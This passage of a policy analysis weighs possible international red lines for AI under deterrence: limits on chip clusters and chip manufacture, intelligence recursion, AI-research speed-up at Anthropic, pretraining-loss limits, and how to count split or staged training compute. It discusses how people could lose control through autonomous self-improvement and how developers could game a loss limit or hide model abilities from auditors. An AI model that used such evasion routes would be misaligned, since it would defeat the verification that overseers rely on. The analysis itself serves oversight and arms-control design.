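A deterrer could not enforce this limit from abroad. The draft relies on governments to search their own territory, using sales records, police powers and interviews with people who build data centers, while international inspectors watch. The limit would also have to shrink as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years to give the same protection. This is one reason the draft also restricts research.

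Governments could start with a higher threshold. Scher and colleagues describe a version in which governments would bring all sites with more than 100,000 chips under monitoring within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 within another 30. Starting with the largest sites would match what intelligence services can find, but would give states more time to hide smaller ones. Negotiators accepted a similar compromise in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were difficult to detect.

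### When the clusters already exist

Any of these limits would apply to sites that companies have already built. Epoch AI's records show more than 20 sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of May 2026, only one of them in China. If a government announced that it would not tolerate clusters of that size, it would be demanding that others shut down or dismantle existing ones, which is compellence. It would also be asking them to give up enormous investments, such as Colossus 2, which Epoch AI estimates cost $35.8 billion.

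States have agreed to such sacrifices by treaty. As Scher and colleagues point out, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. But under these treaties each state gave up weapons in return for cuts by others, while a state that faces only a threat gets only safety from attack.

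A freeze requires less of the challenger, which can comply by doing nothing new, so the other side can rely on deterrence. In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of strategic missile launchers. The status quo can also serve as a focal point. If a government proposes a limit of 300,000 chips, its rival can ask why the limit shouldn't be 400,000, but "no more than now" stands out from every other amount.

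The two sides would still have to agree on what exists and whether half-finished buildings count. Outsiders know only some of the sites, and their estimates are often off by tens of percent. If the freeze applied to buildings or megawatts, companies could keep adding computing by replacing old chips with better ones. The different growth rates of the two records suggest that computing per megawatt grows roughly 40 percent a year.

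The hardest obstacle to a freeze may be that Beijing would probably see it as a demand to stay behind, since Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing of Colossus 2. A freeze would also be hard to time. At the recent rate of growth, the largest site would be about 11 times as large after two years of negotiations.

A red line could instead leave existing sites alone and forbid any larger than those already built, such as one with more than two million H100-equivalents. That would be deterrence for every country, but it may not prevent much, because a site as large as Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in less than three days. The limit would help only if the dangerous model needed far more operations, such as 10^28, which would take a site of that size about 260 days.

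A ban on large *undeclared* sites would not require a size limit above that of the largest existing cluster. Governments could keep their existing data centers if they disclosed the locations, much as the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons under START. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would then be a clear violation whatever its operator was doing there. Some states might refuse to disclose military data centers, and Barnett notes that even an honest government may struggle to prove that it has declared every site. But since declaring a site is a small burden compared with dismantling it, other governments could learn something from a refusal.

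### Moving the line back to chip manufacture

MIRI suggests two early lines, one at the concentration of computing in data centers and the other at the manufacture of advanced chips. A deterrer that acts on these physical ingredients could see what it was threatening and might be able to deny it to the challenger, which is much harder once developers are building a dangerous model. It would be trying to prevent advanced AI development altogether instead of policing a project already under way.

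Chip manufacture looks like a good place to do this. Barnett describes a supply chain in which a few factories make virtually all of the most advanced chips, and a handful of companies supply the special memory and the lithography machines that print the circuits. New manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Tracking new chips as they leave a few factories is considerably easier than finding chips after they are sold.

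The warning time could also be much longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the supply chain behind them, a country that wanted to start again might need a decade or more, compared with 29 days for a country that already has 100,000 working chips. They still rejected this option because they wanted people to be able to keep using existing AI models.

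Without that dismantling, a ban on making new chips would come too late to stop a run of 10^26 FLOP. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and a challenger could complete the run in a month with 0.5% of them. Governments would need to track the existing chips too.

Geography also complicates the threat. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so if China threatened the source of American computing, it would mainly be threatening an island that the United States may fight to defend. An American threat against China's own chip production would be aimed at factories inside China.

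It would also be hard to define which chips count. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that no clear boundary separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Their broader category covers every chip made with a 28-nanometer or finer process, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. A narrower definition would give manufacturers a reason to design chips that fall just outside it.

A limit on production or on large clusters would place the greatest burden on people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. Most of the world's AI computing probably belongs to users other than the five leading developers, and some of it supports work in biology and robotics. The limit would restrict all of these users. Scher and colleagues also expect their plan to hurt industry and financial markets and to give up the American lead.

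Their draft tries to reduce that burden by allowing production to continue under supervision. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data center, and production would stop only at factories where they could not track the chips. Barnett suggests a milder step that governments could take now, which is to limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing remotely. This would keep most of the chips in a few large data centers.

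## A line at what a model can do

A deterrer fears a model with some dangerous ability. Limits on chips and operations are a proxy for that ability, so they also restrict a great deal of harmless work. A deterrer could instead name the ability and threaten to respond if a rival builds a model that has it. This kind of line, called a capability milestone, stays just as strict as algorithms improve, because a developer that reaches it with a tenth of the usual computing has still reached it. But it is harder to check than a limit on chips, which can be counted, because two experts with the same evidence may disagree about what a model can do.

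### The case for intelligence recursion

The best-known candidate is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their own successors. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, defines it as "fully autonomous AI research and development" and distinguishes it from today's research, in which AI assists people.

Some of those critics doubted that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one, because the leader could expand its research effort far beyond what its human staff could do. They note that most of the leading companies are planning for this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written about doing a decade's worth of research in a year or a month. The companies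 may be wrong, but Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state can't stake its security on that possibility.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think recursion is a plausible way for people to lose control of AI, since the systems would design their successors with broad freedom and very little supervision. Even the challenger's allies would then have reason to object to it. A threat against recursion also leaves other kinds of AI development open, so a challenger could avoid sabotage by choosing a less risky method. A threat against "AGI", a threshold they call vacuous, would have none of these advantages.

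MIRI points out that the original MAIM paper also listed sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities. Neither capability is specific to one way of building AI, and a developer might acquire either one just by improving its general-purpose model.

### How much warning it would give

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's essay on MAIM, objected that this line comes too late, that developers approach it gradually, and that a model can gain abilities after training. On the first point, he feared that recursion could finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that this is long enough for a rival to disrupt the process.

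Both forecasts can come from the same simple calculation:

warning time = years of ordinary progress still needed ÷ speed-up from recursion

| Speed-up | 2 years of progress needed | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 20 times | 5 weeks | 3 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 1 week | 18 days | 5 weeks |

A deterrer that needs 90 days to detect recursion, decide what to do and act would be in time in five of these nine cases, in one of them by about a day. Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth. The table is also based on a constant speed-up, but each new model might speed up research further, and a shortage of computing for experiments might slow it down.

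Hendrycks and Khoja's second answer is that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, states could support earlier lines with the inspection arrangements that MAIM recommends. Those lines would depend on inspections that a rival hasn't yet accepted.

The word "fully" also leaves a challenger room to approach by degrees. Suppose AI systems do their part of the research almost instantly, and people still do the rest at their usual speed. Then

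greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work left to people

If people still do 5 percent of the work, research can go up to 20 times as fast as before, and if they do 1 percent, up to 100 times. A company that kept a few employees to approve the AI's plans would not have crossed a line drawn at full autonomy, but its rivals could get almost as little warning as if it had.

Abecassis considered drawing the line earlier, at the development of models that could automate AI research rather than at their use. But ability in AI research tends to come with ability in programming, so a deterrer would also be threatening the next good programming model, even though MAIM's supporters hoped that ordinary progress could continue. The earlier line might still miss a model whose ability to do AI research emerged only after its developer had finished testing it.

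### What AI researchers think of it

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews conducted with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

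The participants split over whether red lines were a good response, though almost all favored some kind of transparency. The interviewers defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, so the participants were judging something closer to regulation than to a threat of airstrikes. One researcher at a frontier company already expected verification to be "a nightmare," and the participants' doubts about enforcement would presumably be stronger if the enforcer were a hostile state.

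A forecasting researcher at a nonprofit complained that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. If the line were a score of 90 percent on some set of research problems, anyone with the model could check it, but a model might reach 90 percent and be of little use in a real laboratory, or score 80 percent and be extremely useful. A line at "autonomous self-improvement" stays close to the danger, but two governments could argue for years about what it means.

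The participants also disagreed about timing. One thought that a line drawn too early would hold back useful work and a line drawn too late would be useless when people needed it. Another expected AI to pass some of the proposed thresholds without much happening, which would make the people who had set them look silly. A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy." That is a fair description of what a deterrer wants, because a crude rule leaves the challenger less to argue about.

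Seventeen of the 25 expected that developers or governments would increasingly keep the models with the most advanced programming or research abilities for themselves. If they are right, the first model to cross this line may be one that outsiders have never used.

The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who agreed came through personal contacts and referrals. Field alone devised the categories for the answers, and an AI system sorted participants into positions. The interviews are more than a year old. One participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, and by late 2026 some employees at Anthropic were reporting larger gains than that.

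### Trying to tell whether a company has got there

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it let outsiders study the question. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the work for eleven weeks. They reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

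The main evidence is an index that combines results from many tests. Anthropic's scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

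METR also guesses that about 80 percent of the speed-up came from AI, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Readers can't check much of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

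Anthropic has had to apply a threshold of its own, described in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the cause is plausibly AI instead of more computing. In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it.

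METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company can tolerate this kind of disagreement because the consequence is more precautions. If the threshold were a red line, a foreign government would have to decide whether to attack over the difference between 1.97 and 2.

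The answer also depends heavily on what someone measures. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing personally, calculates that this implies a researcher's effective output has at least doubled, if each line is as good as before. Others at METR disagree. METR (2026) found a similar gap in a May survey, in which the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but put the gain in the *value* of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

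Cotra explains how these figures could differ so much and all be roughly right. Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, then

overall speed-up = share from compute + share from algorithms × speed-up in algorithms

Suppose half of earlier progress came from more computing and half from better algorithms. To double the total rate of progress, algorithms must improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Finding better algorithms takes labor and computing for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing stays the same, labor must become 3 × 3 = 9 times as productive. Cotra's range at this step is 4 to 9, which rises to about 10 because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

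| What someone measures at Anthropic | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Rise in test scores, with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Rise in test scores, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times |
| Code merged per day | 8 times |
| Researchers' labor, as Cotra infers it | about 10 times |
| Researchers' labor, as staff informally report it | about 12 times |

Reports from staff are the weakest of these. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall risk and that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. People may also mean different things by the same number. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one strict definition of a fourfold gain, which is that the company would be just as happy to trade its AI tools for technical employees who did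 everything four times as fast, including meetings. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had gained that much.

None of these figures measures autonomy. A company can move twice as fast while people still choose the experiments, and a deterrer that draws its line at full autonomy would need to know whether people still make those choices. The company's public statements might not settle the question. For example, it might report that people still steer most of its code changes, and a month later one of its executives might credit recursive self-improvement for its recent gains.

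The two statements don't conflict if the executive only means that AI helps build its successors, a much looser standard than Hendrycks and Khoja's definition. But a foreign intelligence service could read the first statement as a denial that the company had reached the line and the second as an admission that it had.

METR had access that no deterrer is likely to get, yet it could only narrow its estimate to a range of about 1.3 to 3. Anthropic said its redactions aimed to remove information that could help other AI developers. A rival state is another AI developer or the protector of several, so the evidence that would convince it that a company was below the line could also help it catch up. The November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder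 to measure.

### A limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a measure that would avoid most of these judgments. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict an enormous body of data, and that the many other techniques mainly harness it. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model does at this, using text that it did not see in training:

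loss = −average of ln(probability the model gave to each correct fragment)

A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.693. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

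A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on FLOP because it accounts for better pretraining methods as soon as developers use them. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks it is "directionally much better than just compute" for that reason. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has also remained useful while many tests of specific abilities have become obsolete.

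Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models along with the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. A developer would have taken eleven months to get from 0.70 to 0.68 at the old rate but takes about seven weeks at the new one, so governments would have little time to argue about where in that range to set the limit.

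The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, so the steeper line is probably based on only a few of them. The data also come from a single set of text, drawn from OpenAI's own code. Models could have become much better at predicting that code without improving as much on other text.

### Ways around the loss limit

The most serious objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Such a limit would give developers a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which worries Kaplan because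 reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, go further in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for a developer to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher with more reinforcement learning alone. That AI researcher could then probably build still smarter systems without breaking the limit. If so, intelligence recursion could begin even if every company complied with the limit on loss.

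Developers would also keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company that later broke the limit could apply them all at once and return to near the old trend. A thief could do the same with stolen methods. Larsen and colleagues note that nearly every proposal for slowing AI down creates some reserve of this kind.

A developer could also cheat by raising a model's measured loss. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would give any fragment containing that letter a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite and it would appear far from the limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but a subtler version would work. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.66 and the limit is 0.68. If the developer makes the model assign one in every thousand correct fragments a probability about 500 million times too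 low, the average loss rises by 0.02 and the model appears to comply, though its useful abilities might hardly change.

Some changes would be hard to classify as cheating. A developer might train its model to predict several fragments at once, or might break text into fragments in a new way.

Davidmanheim points out that the last of these already makes companies hard to compare, because Anthropic splits text into many more fragments per word than OpenAI does. Suppose one company splits a passage into 1,300 fragments and another splits it into 1,800. If their models predict the whole passage equally well and the first has a loss of 0.70 per fragment, the second has a loss of only 0.51 and would appear to have crossed a limit that the first had not reached. Dividing by the number of characters instead of fragments would fix this, and people at OpenAI quickly replied that adjusting the figures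 wasn't hard. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint is that someone who proposes a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave it to others to explain why it needs changing to be fair.

Larsen and colleagues still favor a limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think a rough standard would slow progress somewhat and that people could amend it as they found loopholes. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but considers a limit on pretraining alone "fundamentally insufficient". He would stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

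### If a rival state had to enforce it

Developers would set Pachocki's limits for themselves. Each company knows its model's loss exactly because its engineers monitor it throughout training. Companies that want the arrangement to work can correct a bad definition when they find one, and a company that breaks its commitment loses some trust.

A rival government would see almost none of this, because a data center looks the same from outside whether the model being trained there has a loss of 0.71 or 0.67. Using the finished model wouldn't help much either, since reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions and so hides the loss it had after pretraining. Spies could steal a copy of the pretrained model and test it, but by then the challenger would already have the model that the threat was supposed to prevent.

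Auditors could measure the loss directly if the challenger let them in. Larsen and colleagues would have them read the training algorithms and data, then train the model a little further to bring out any abilities the developer had hidden. A state that suspected its rival of espionage would find that hard to accept. The same difficulty affects limits on how companies divide their computing. Larsen and Dean expect any verified slowdown to create strong pressure to cheat, and they think their basic method of logging workloads would not withstand it. With additional measures, they believe auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent.

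A threat of force would also make companies want a high loss on the test, whereas today they usually want a low one because it means they have a good model. Test text is normally kept secret to stop people from studying the answers, but here secrecy would protect the test from people who had trained a model to fail.

The two governments would also have to agree on when to lift the limit. Pachocki would lift it once researchers reached a milestone in monitoring AI. A deterrer that was content to see its rival held back could always say the monitoring wasn't good enough yet. The rival would expect this, so it might treat a temporary limit as permanent.

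Beijing might find a loss limit easier to accept than a freeze on cluster sizes in one respect, because the limit would stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up. Washington would find it harder to accept for the same reason, since American companies would have to wait at the limit while Chinese ones approached it.

### Capability lines and the four tests

| Line | Arbitrary? | Imprecise? | Unverifiable? | Incomplete? |
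|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | No | Yes | Yes, without inspectors | Partly: a few people can stay involved |
| AI research at twice its old speed | Yes | Yes | Largely, even with access | Partly: the gains may come more slowly |
| A fixed pretraining loss | Yes | No, once both sides agree on the text and the units | Yes, without inspectors | Yes: reinforcement learning |

Intelligence recursion does best on the first test. "No people" differs in kind from "few people," much as "no gas" differed from "a little gas," and governments have already heard a similar line proposed. Field and colleagues quote a 2024 Beijing declaration by Chinese and Western scientists: "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval." But people who accept that wording may still disagree about the danger. One interviewee, a professor from China, said that people there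 mostly don't believe in an intelligence explosion and that Chinese companies just want to make money from AI.

That declaration also shows how imprecise the line is. It forbids self-improvement without approval, so a company could comply by having an employee approve each new model without understanding it. Hendrycks and Khoja think a line can deter without being exact, but the two sides would still need some shared idea of how much human involvement is enough. A measure such as the share of code changes that need a person would be only a crude guide.

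A fixed loss has nearly the opposite strengths. Once both sides agreed on a set of text and a way of counting, an inspector with access to the model could check in an afternoon whether it had crossed the limit. But nothing special is known to happen at 0.68. Pachocki chose the window by extrapolating from recent progress, and a challenger could fairly ask why the limit should not be 0.66.

The incompleteness of a limit on loss is harder to fix, because a deterrer would also have to limit reinforcement learning. Nobody has proposed a measure of that stage as simple as loss. The obvious substitute is the amount of computing it uses, but a developer can spread that computing over many runs and sites.

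## Counting training that is split between sites or done in stages

Developers already split the training of a single model across several sites and many runs, mostly for ordinary reasons. One site may not have enough electricity for all the chips, and each stage of training teaches the model something different. A limit of 10^26 FLOP therefore means little until both governments agree on which operations to add together.

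### How several sites train one model

In conventional training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of data. The groups combine their results before any of them takes the next step. They may do this every few seconds, so they need very fast connections.

DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), a method that Google researchers published in 2023, lets each site work alone for much longer. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the cycle:

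1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 30.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the cycle began.
4. The sites exchange these changes, average them, and use the average to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model and starts again.

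Suppose one parameter starts at 0.50, and three sites move it to 0.53, 0.56 and 0.50. The average change is 0.03, so in the simplest version the shared model's new value is 0.53. In practice the software also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds.

Sites that exchange changes every 30 steps send about a thirtieth as much data as sites that do so at every step. The resulting model is slightly worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a small test with two machines. When they exchanged changes every 128 steps, they sent 94 gigabytes and reached a perplexity of 35.4 (lower is better). When they exchanged them every 512 steps, they sent 24 gigabytes and perplexity rose to 36.4. Machines that synchronized at every step reached 34.1.

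*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush and colleagues at Google, describes a newer version in which sites don't have to wait for one another. It divides the model into 24 pieces and merges one at each step. A central program collects that piece from whichever sites are ready and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. If a site breaks down, the others continue, and it catches up when it returns. Sites can also join for part of a run, for example at night when their chips would otherwise be idle.

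### What developers have trained this way

Charles and colleagues found that, with eight copies, a model of 35 million parameters ended with a loss 3.9 percent higher, meaning lower quality, than under conventional training. At 2.4 billion parameters the gap was only 1.1 percent, and with two copies the larger model did very slightly better than under conventional training.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) expresses these results in terms of training compute. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute, so a developer needs about 1.5 times as much to get an equally good model. If the trend continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as one site. By the same trend, five sites would need about 1.4 times as much.

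That may be too pessimistic for large models. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that training split across eight sites matched conventional training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. But the longest run in their paper took only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, less than 1/3,000 of 10^26, so the result doesn't prove that the same holds for frontier models.

Their experiments mostly simulated the distance between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes a real test in which Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can get without building a new network. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronization.

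Other groups have trained models over the ordinary internet. The largest such run described here is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that up to 20 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes that software had compressed more than 146-fold. The chips were therefore computing about 94.5 percent of the time. (That figure leaves out the time chips lose within a site, so it isn't comparable to the 40 percent utilization assumed earlier.)

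Covenant-72B did about as well as Meta's similarly sized LLaMA-2-70B on several tests and worse on others. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so the result shows that the method works but not that it can produce a leading model. By the usual formula, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/200 of 10^26. *DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a similar system for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

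Epoch AI thinks slow connections won't stop training runs over the internet from growing much larger, but it doubts that these projects can gather enough chips. The largest such runs it knew of at the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. Their compute had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI didn't expect them to catch up this decade.

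Internet projects can reach a fixed line more easily than they can catch up with the largest training runs, which keep growing. If these projects kept growing 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B, one would pass 10^26 FLOP in a little under two years. Whether they could keep growing that fast depends on how many people join. Epoch AI estimates that a network as large as Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin's could perform about 3 × 10^27.

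The largest companies can lay their own fiber instead of relying on the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 1.5 across several data centers. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days, which is 500 times the limit considered here.

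These sites would synchronize after every batch, in the conventional way. Each batch would take almost five seconds to process and each exchange less than a quarter of a second, so the run would last at most five days longer than at one site. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power, because a network of sites is harder to run and needs more permits.

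A government therefore can't treat splitting as a sign of bad faith. Kryś and colleagues point out that methods for splitting training change how developers can use their chips without reducing how many operations they need, so the full total can still be counted if someone adds up all the sites.

### Training in stages

Even at a single site, developers rarely build a model in one continuous run. After the main pretraining, they may continue training on newer or better text. They then fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning. They may also use distillation, which trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Months later, they can repeat any of these stages on the finished model.

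The amount of computing used in a training stage is a poor guide to how much that stage changes the model. Covenant-72B is a simple example of training in stages. Its developers trained it on about 1.09 trillion fragments of web text, then on 14.2 billion fragments of higher-quality material, and finally on 14.8 billion fragments of conversations and worked tasks. The two later stages used less than 3 percent of the data, but they turned a predictor of web text into a usable chatbot.

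Reinforcement learning adds another counting problem, because the model has to attempt many tasks before the software can learn from the results. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, for which the company Prime Intellect used a network of more than 800 machines to improve an existing model. The machines that generated attempts at the tasks used four times as much computing as those that updated the parameters. If one government counted only the updates and another counted everything, the second government's total for that stage would be five times as large.

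### One model, several totals

Suppose a red line forbids training above 10^26 FLOP, and a developer builds a model in three stages:

| Stage | Whole stage | At each of five equal sites |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Further pretraining | 3 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 |
| Total | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

An inspector who counts each run separately finds no crossing, because the largest run is 40 percent below the limit. Counting each site separately gives even smaller totals, since no site has performed more than 2.2 × 10^25 operations over the whole project. An inspector finds the crossing only by adding up every stage at every site, which gives 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

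The developer could have chosen these amounts without considering the limit. With 20,000 H100s at each site and the utilization assumed earlier, all three stages would take about 32 days, which would be ordinary for a large company. Each site would also be well below a limit of 100,000 chips per cluster.

The result also depends on whether the two governments count the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Suppose these attempts account for four-fifths of that stage's computation, as in INTELLECT-2. If the governments have agreed to count only parameter updates, the stage adds 4 × 10^24 instead of 2 × 10^25. The model's total is then 9.4 × 10^25, and the developer has complied.

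A rule that counts every operation equally is slightly too strict for split training. If Epoch AI's estimate of the penalty for splitting holds, the five-site model would be only about as good as a model trained at one site with 8 × 10^25 FLOP. But counting equally is simpler than discounting the five-site total to match. The penalty is uncertain and seems to shrink as models grow, so a discount would give the governments one more number to dispute.

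### What to count

A rule's unit of account is the scope within which computing is added up and compared with the limit. The main candidates are a single run, a site, a model's whole history, and all of one developer's computing in a year.

| Unit | What it misses | Innocent work it catches |
|---|---|---|
| A run | Later stages | Large models for narrow purposes, such as weather forecasting |
| A site | Training shared among sites | Customer service, and unrelated projects in the same building |
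| A model's history | Experiments, abandoned attempts and possibly a teacher's training | Small adaptations of large models |
| A developer's year | Projects that several companies share or that continue into the next year | The ordinary business of most large AI companies |

A training run has no fixed beginning or end, even though it seems the most natural unit to count. Developers stop to repair equipment and resume from a saved copy, and they change plans along the way. Covenant-72B's developers extended their schedule when fewer participants joined than expected, and they finished pretraining with a short phase on better data. Someone could count that phase as the end of the main run or as a separate run.

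A site is easier to define because it has an address. But a rule that counts all the computing at a site would cover far too much. One H100 at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so any site with more than about 8,000 of them would pass 10^26 annually, even if they were used only to answer customers' questions. A rule that counts only training would lose the advantage of simplicity, because an inspector would have to examine what the computers were running.

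Counting by developer has the same drawback. A company with computing equal to Huawei's site at Horinger, about 81,000 H100s, could perform 10^27 operations a year. A limit high enough not to restrict that company would also allow it to train ten models of the forbidden size. The strong advantage of counting by developer is that it covers experiments and artificial training data without anyone having to decide which model they belong to. It could work as a second, much higher limit that applies only to research and training.

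A rule that counts computing by developer doesn't fit a project without a single developer. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "decentralised" for training in which a community supplies the chips and no central organization coordinates the work. Covenant-72B came close. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, and they could join or leave without anyone's approval. Counting each participant's computing separately would miss nearly all of the run's total, and a deterrer might struggle to say which state was the challenger.

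A count over a model's history handles both splitting and staging, which makes it the best main unit for a limit on training compute. It needs a rule for models that share part of their history:

total for a model = all the operations that shaped its parameters, each counted once

For example, a company might use 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a general model, then 2 × 10^25 to train each of five specialized versions. Each version's total is 1.1 × 10^26, because it includes the general model's training. The company's total is 1.9 × 10^26, not 5.5 × 10^26, because it trained the general model only once.

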